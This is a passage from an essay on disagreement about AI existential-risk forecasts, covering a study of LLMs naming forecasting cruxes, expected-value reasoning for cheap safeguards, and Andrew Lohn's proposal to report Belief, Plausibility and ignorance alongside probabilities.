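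People may also be poor at naming their own cruxes. Constantin found that she had never seriously thought about what would happen if AGI arrived, so she couldn't have said beforehand which later steps mattered to her. Language models seem to have a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times, then compared the cruxes the models named in advance with the questions on which the forecasts actually differed. The two sets overlapped less than a random shuffle would produce.

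For one game, a model predicted that the crux would be whether free throws became decisive, but the forecasts differed over facts such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Reber and colleagues got better results by comparing many finished forecasts. Their study doesn't show that people make the same mistake, but as a precaution, it seems sensible to have people write out their full reasoning before anyone decides what the crux is.

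### Acting without agreeing

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever the risk is. With about eight billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect the safeguard to save 160 million lives. Someone who puts it at 0.12%, the sceptics' final median, would expect it to save about 960,000. Both have reason to support the safeguard if it is cheap. This helps explain how a sceptic in the eight-week exercise could call even a 1% risk too high, and how AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" could agree that developers should be open about their safety measures.

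The agreement ends when a measure would sacrifice large benefits or create dangers of its own. Halting AI research for a decade would delay its benefits, including medical ones, and a sceptic might reasonably expect the delay to cause more than 960,000 deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, so in their view this could increase the total risk. Some sceptics also reject the calculation itself, because it would justify spending money on any imagined catastrophe that someone had assigned a small probability.

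Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but add that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a way to show how little anyone knows. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

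He explains the idea with a die that has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The evidence for rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6, and the gap between the two is ignorance. Someone who estimates from the visible sides alone would say 1/3.

An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two:

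probability = certainty of catastrophe ÷ (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

He shows that the two groups of forecasters, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe.

| | Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
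| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In that case they would disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much remains unknown. Lohn doesn't think this is what the forecasters meant. Judging by their arguments, he expects the concerned group to have claimed more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics more against it.

The table also shows a weakness in the proposal. Lohn's formula leaves out the unknown part, so the concerned group gets a probability of 25% from almost no evidence. If we use the same evidence but split the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and safety, the sceptics' probability becomes 25% and the concerned group's 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a twofold one.

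Combining experts' estimates causes a similar problem. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both experts instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, and admits that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have more practice with probabilities.

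Belief and Plausibility estimates would also make it hard to hold forecasters accountable. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* points out that people who state probabilities stake their reputations on them. A forecaster who gives many events a 20% chance is wrong if half of them happen, but one who gives each a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% has ruled out almost nothing. A high Plausibility can't be used to set priorities either, because even an alien invasion would have a high Plausibility.

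Lohn's two questions are useful even without the mathematics. Two sceptics may both put the risk at 0.1%, one because they have strong evidence that AI will be safe, and the other because most predicted disasters don't happen, with hardly any evidence about AI itself. The second has much more reason to fund experiments on AI goals and oversight.
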